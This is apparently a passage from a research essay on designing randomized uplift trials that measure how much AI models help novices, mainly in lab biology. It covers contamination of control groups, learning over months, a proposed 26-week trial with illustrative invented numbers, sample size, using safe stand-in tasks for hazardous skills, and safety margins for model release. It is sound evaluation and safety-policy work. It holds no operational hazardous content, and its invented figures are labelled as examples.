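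*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version. This is right for a trial that measures how much people learn, because improvements in the model could otherwise be mistaken for improvements in the user's skill. But attackers use whatever version the company offers at the time, so letting the version change makes for a more realistic test of total uplift. Researchers who do this need to record the date of every change.

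**People get better at using AI.** A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the same participants would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with language models. Some of that familiarity comes from outside the trial, and the control group gains it too. Researchers can measure AI skill before assigning people to groups and balance the groups on it, but they need to measure it again at the end.

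**The control group can use AI too.** Anyone in an AI trial can open a chatbot at home, whereas people in the control group of a drug trial probably can't obtain the drug. If 30% of the control group used AI as much as the AI group did, a true gap of 20 percentage points would be measured as 14. In the eight-week trial, Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on the study laptops and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions, but others may have used AI without admitting it.

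Some of the practitioners suggest an "amnesty" after the trial, when participants can admit to using AI without losing pay or facing another penalty. A bonus for success makes participants more like a motivated attacker, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

Existing reporting standards cover only part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to name the exact model version and describe how they got the best performance out of it, but its appendix gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. The 2026 guidelines have 33 items written for trials with people. These include checks on who actually used AI and on harms such as loss of skill, which may appear only after long use or once people no longer have the AI. Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines makes trials better.

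### Design options

Researchers can add several features to a trial to find out what longer use does.

| Feature | What it isolates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow self-study | Learning between sessions | Less control over who uses AI |
| Test people repeatedly over months | How the gap between the groups changes | Each test is also practice |
| Remove the AI for a test | Retained skill | Leaves out performance with AI |
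| Set a new task after training | Skill that carries over to other work | Researchers must build tasks of equal difficulty |
| Include trained AI users | The benefit of knowing how to use a model | Training may also teach the subject |
| Admit people in waves as models change | The effect of better models | Each wave needs its own control group |
| Count steps as well as completions | Progress when few people finish | More steps may not lead to more completions |

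Allowing self-study would remove one of the least realistic rules in the eight-week trial. Researchers could let participants take the study laptops home, with the same blocks and usage records. But they could not stop people in the control group from using AI on a phone, so there would probably be some contamination.

When participants learn that they will be tested without AI can affect how they do. Liu and colleagues removed the assistant without warning in their fraction experiments, and the surprise may partly explain why people gave up more. But participants who know months ahead that they will lose the AI have a reason to study that an attacker doesn't have. Telling them on the morning of the test is a reasonable compromise.

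Testing people repeatedly is a problem because they learn from the tests. Researchers can limit this extra practice by testing a different, randomly chosen part of each group at each date. They then can't follow one person's scores over time, but they can still record when each person completes each step of the ordinary work.

If participants in a September wave do better with AI than those in a March wave, the models may have improved, or the public may have become better at using them. Randomly assigning some September participants to the March model would separate the two explanations. This requires the company to keep the old model available, and several practitioners want companies to guarantee this.

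Measuring which steps people complete works best if researchers choose the steps in advance and include early ones. Hong and colleagues registered one milestone for each task before the trial, but these came too late in the tasks to show much about the progress of most people, who never got that far.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying how much training people have with the model and how often they can use it, instead of keeping both fixed. They also recommend running the AI alone on the same tasks. This takes little extra work once a trial has its tasks, and it would show whether trained people contribute something or just pass on the model's answers.

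### A trial that would separate teaching from answering

One trial design could measure both immediate help and learning. It would test a lawful skill that takes months to acquire, such as ordinary laboratory methods with harmless materials.

1. Researchers recruit 400 novices, test them without AI and give everyone the same short lesson in using a model.
2. They randomly assign 200 people to learn with AI and the internet, and 200 to learn with the internet alone. Everyone attempts a first task under those conditions in the first week, which amounts to an ordinary short uplift trial.
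3. Both groups then practise for 26 weeks, with 16 hours of sessions a week and self-study on monitored laptops. The AI group keeps the same model version throughout.
4. In the final week, everyone attempts a new task. Researchers randomly give AI to half of each group for this task, including half of the people who learned without it.

The endpoint is whether a participant completes the final task within a fixed time. Participants who drop out count as not completing it. Researchers also record when each participant completes each step and whether the participant notices wrong advice.

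The results could look like this, in an invented example with 100 people in each cell:

| How people learned | Completed the final task without AI | Completed it with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 30% | 45% |
| AI and internet | 40% | 60% |

Compared with never having AI, having it only for the final task adds 15 percentage points, which is the effect of its answers. Having it only while learning adds 10 points, which is the effect of its teaching. An attacker who had AI throughout would be 30 points ahead. That is 5 points more than the two effects combined, because six months of practice also made people better at using the model.

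If the bottom row were instead 20% and 50%, learning with AI would have lowered people's unaided skill by 10 points, but those who kept the AI would still be 20 points ahead of people who never had it. Researchers would find the loss in an ordinary education experiment and the gain in an ordinary uplift trial.

The same trial would also show how much to correct the results of short trials. If AI users led by 15 points in the first week and 30 points in the last, a one-week trial would have measured half of the final difference. This comparison works only if the first and last tasks are equally hard, so researchers would need to randomise which task each person got first.

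The difficulty is the number of people the trial would need. With 100 people in each cell, it would have about an 84% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50%, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the 10-point teaching effect. Raising the latter chance to 80% would take about 350 people in each cell, or 1,400 in all. Counting steps might reduce that number.

The advice on sample size also conflicts. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so they want a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter. The 2026 guidelines put more weight on preventing false claims in a new field, and set the significance threshold at p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A conventional trial needs about 90 people per group to detect a rise from 30% to 50%. Either recommendation alone raises that to about 150, and both together raise it to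 about 230. For decisions about dangerous capabilities, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument, though a company that acts on weaker evidence should expect more false alarms.

At $80 per participant-hour, the sessions for 400 people would cost about $13 million. This estimate is probably too high, because METR's post says most of the eight-week trial's costs were fixed. Even so, several companies or governments would need to share the cost of such a trial.

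### Limits on teaching hazardous skills

If participants in a long trial learned a dangerous skill, they would still have it when the trial ended. Researchers can lock away an attack plan, but they can't take back six months of learning. Participants can consent to the risks they run themselves, but they can't consent for the other people who would bear most of the risk if a participant misused the skill.

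Researchers therefore use stand-ins. In the eight-week trial, participants made a virus that cannot replicate by itself, using materials the organisers had assessed as low-risk. Active Site reports that an ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the protocol and that safety officers supervised the work. A longer trial would need the same protections, and it should also avoid teaching one person a complete hazardous sequence, even if each part is harmless alone.

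Using safe tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones limits what researchers can conclude from a trial. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar ones, and suggest that a stand-in should explain more than 25% of the variation in those results. This standard is modest, since it could leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers can also check a stand-in only against other safe tasks, so applying the results to the dangerous task always requires judgement.

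The 2026 guidelines recommend offering AI to the control group after the study, for fairness. In a misuse trial where the model's safety filters are off, this would give more people access to the system the researchers are worried about. It would be better to offer the control group an ordinary model with its safeguards on.

The guidelines also favour sharing data and prompts publicly, which could expose dangerous instructions. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest giving full details only to approved readers. Under a similar arrangement in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, an independent body sees what the developer left out and publishes a statement about it.

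### Do developers allow for longer use?

Until longer trials exist, developers could add a safety margin by assuming that months of use would produce more uplift than a short trial measured. Their published promises give little guidance on how to set this margin. The ones Vaccaro and colleagues quote from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't set a period for measuring a model's help.

Reporting standards don't resolve the mismatch between short trials and longer attacks. The main checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to explain what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, but has no item on how long an attacker would have. The 2026 guidelines include a template that limits each claim to the study period and requires more evidence for anything beyond it. This is good scientific practice, but someone still has to decide, without that evidence, whether to release the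 model. A company could follow both documents and still use a two-day trial to judge what an attacker could do in a year.

Some evaluations account for extra time indirectly. Amazon's graders made allowances for brief notes, and Anthropic counted the critical failures left in people's work with Claude Mythos Preview. Both approaches depend on experts guessing what more time would do. Amazon could have measured this on a small scale with its second day of work, but no control group came back for it.

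### The case for a margin and the case against

The argument for adding a margin is that short trials leave out known advantages, such as months of practice with the model and the tools that others build around it. A company that ignores these advantages because nobody has measured them is in effect assuming that they add nothing, which is also untested. Underestimating what attackers could learn would also do more harm than overestimating it.

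The objection to adding a margin for longer use is that, without evidence for its size, it can justify any conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues give a risk ratio of five as an example of uplift large enough to worry about. In the eight-week trial, the upper limit of the confidence interval for the ratio was 2.62. A company that doubled this limit would get 5.2 and conclude that the danger was possible. If it multiplied by 1.5 instead, it would get 3.9 and rule the danger out, but there is no evidence in the trial for choosing one multiplier over the other.

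A multiplier may also adjust an estimate in the wrong direction. In the learning model, an eight-week trial already overstates the one-year risk ratio, so raising the ratio to allow for longer use would add to the error, although raising the percentage-point difference would improve that estimate. Applying one standard margin to every trial would therefore be a mistake.

The objection is strongest when companies choose a margin after seeing the results, since they can pick whichever number suits them. It is weaker if a company publishes its reasoning before seeing the results. The company could state which measure it is adjusting, what it expects people to gain from more time, and what finding would make it reduce the adjustment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* already requires developers to report what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered it in advance.

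Recording forecasts before the results are known can help researchers spot errors in such estimates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, who predicted the results of the eight-week trial before learning them. Their recorded predictions of how many novices would finish were far too high, so a margin based only on expert opinion could also be badly wrong.

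Vaccaro and colleagues suggest instead predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using an equation fitted to data from earlier trials. This could eventually make many new trials unnecessary. So far there are too few comparable trials to fit the equation reliably, and it could not correct for study length unless some of those trials lasted for months.

### Using short trials in the meantime

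A range of scenarios is more defensible than a single corrected number. In the learning model, completion rates at week 8 could not show whether an AI helped throughout or only with the first step. A company with such a result could publish a projection for each case, then use its records of individual steps to argue for one. Paskov and colleagues likewise recommend combining trials with forecasts and scenario analysis when the question changes faster than researchers can answer it.

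Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer detailed description to statistical tests, and say that regulators do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs one unambiguous answer. Detailed description would help to build the scenarios, but a company about to release a model does face something close to a yes-or-no decision.

The company should be more cautious about that decision if it can't reverse it. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can tighten the safeguards when a longer trial finds more uplift. METR's post argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case if misuse is unlikely. A company can't recall copies of a model it has released for anyone to download, so it should allow for the upper end of the range before releasing one.

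Companies can also develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. The METR post recommends this because reliable filters probably take months to build. Companies can do it without inventing a multiplier to correct for a study's length. The work takes engineers' time, and if the filters go into use early, they will block some legitimate scientific questions.
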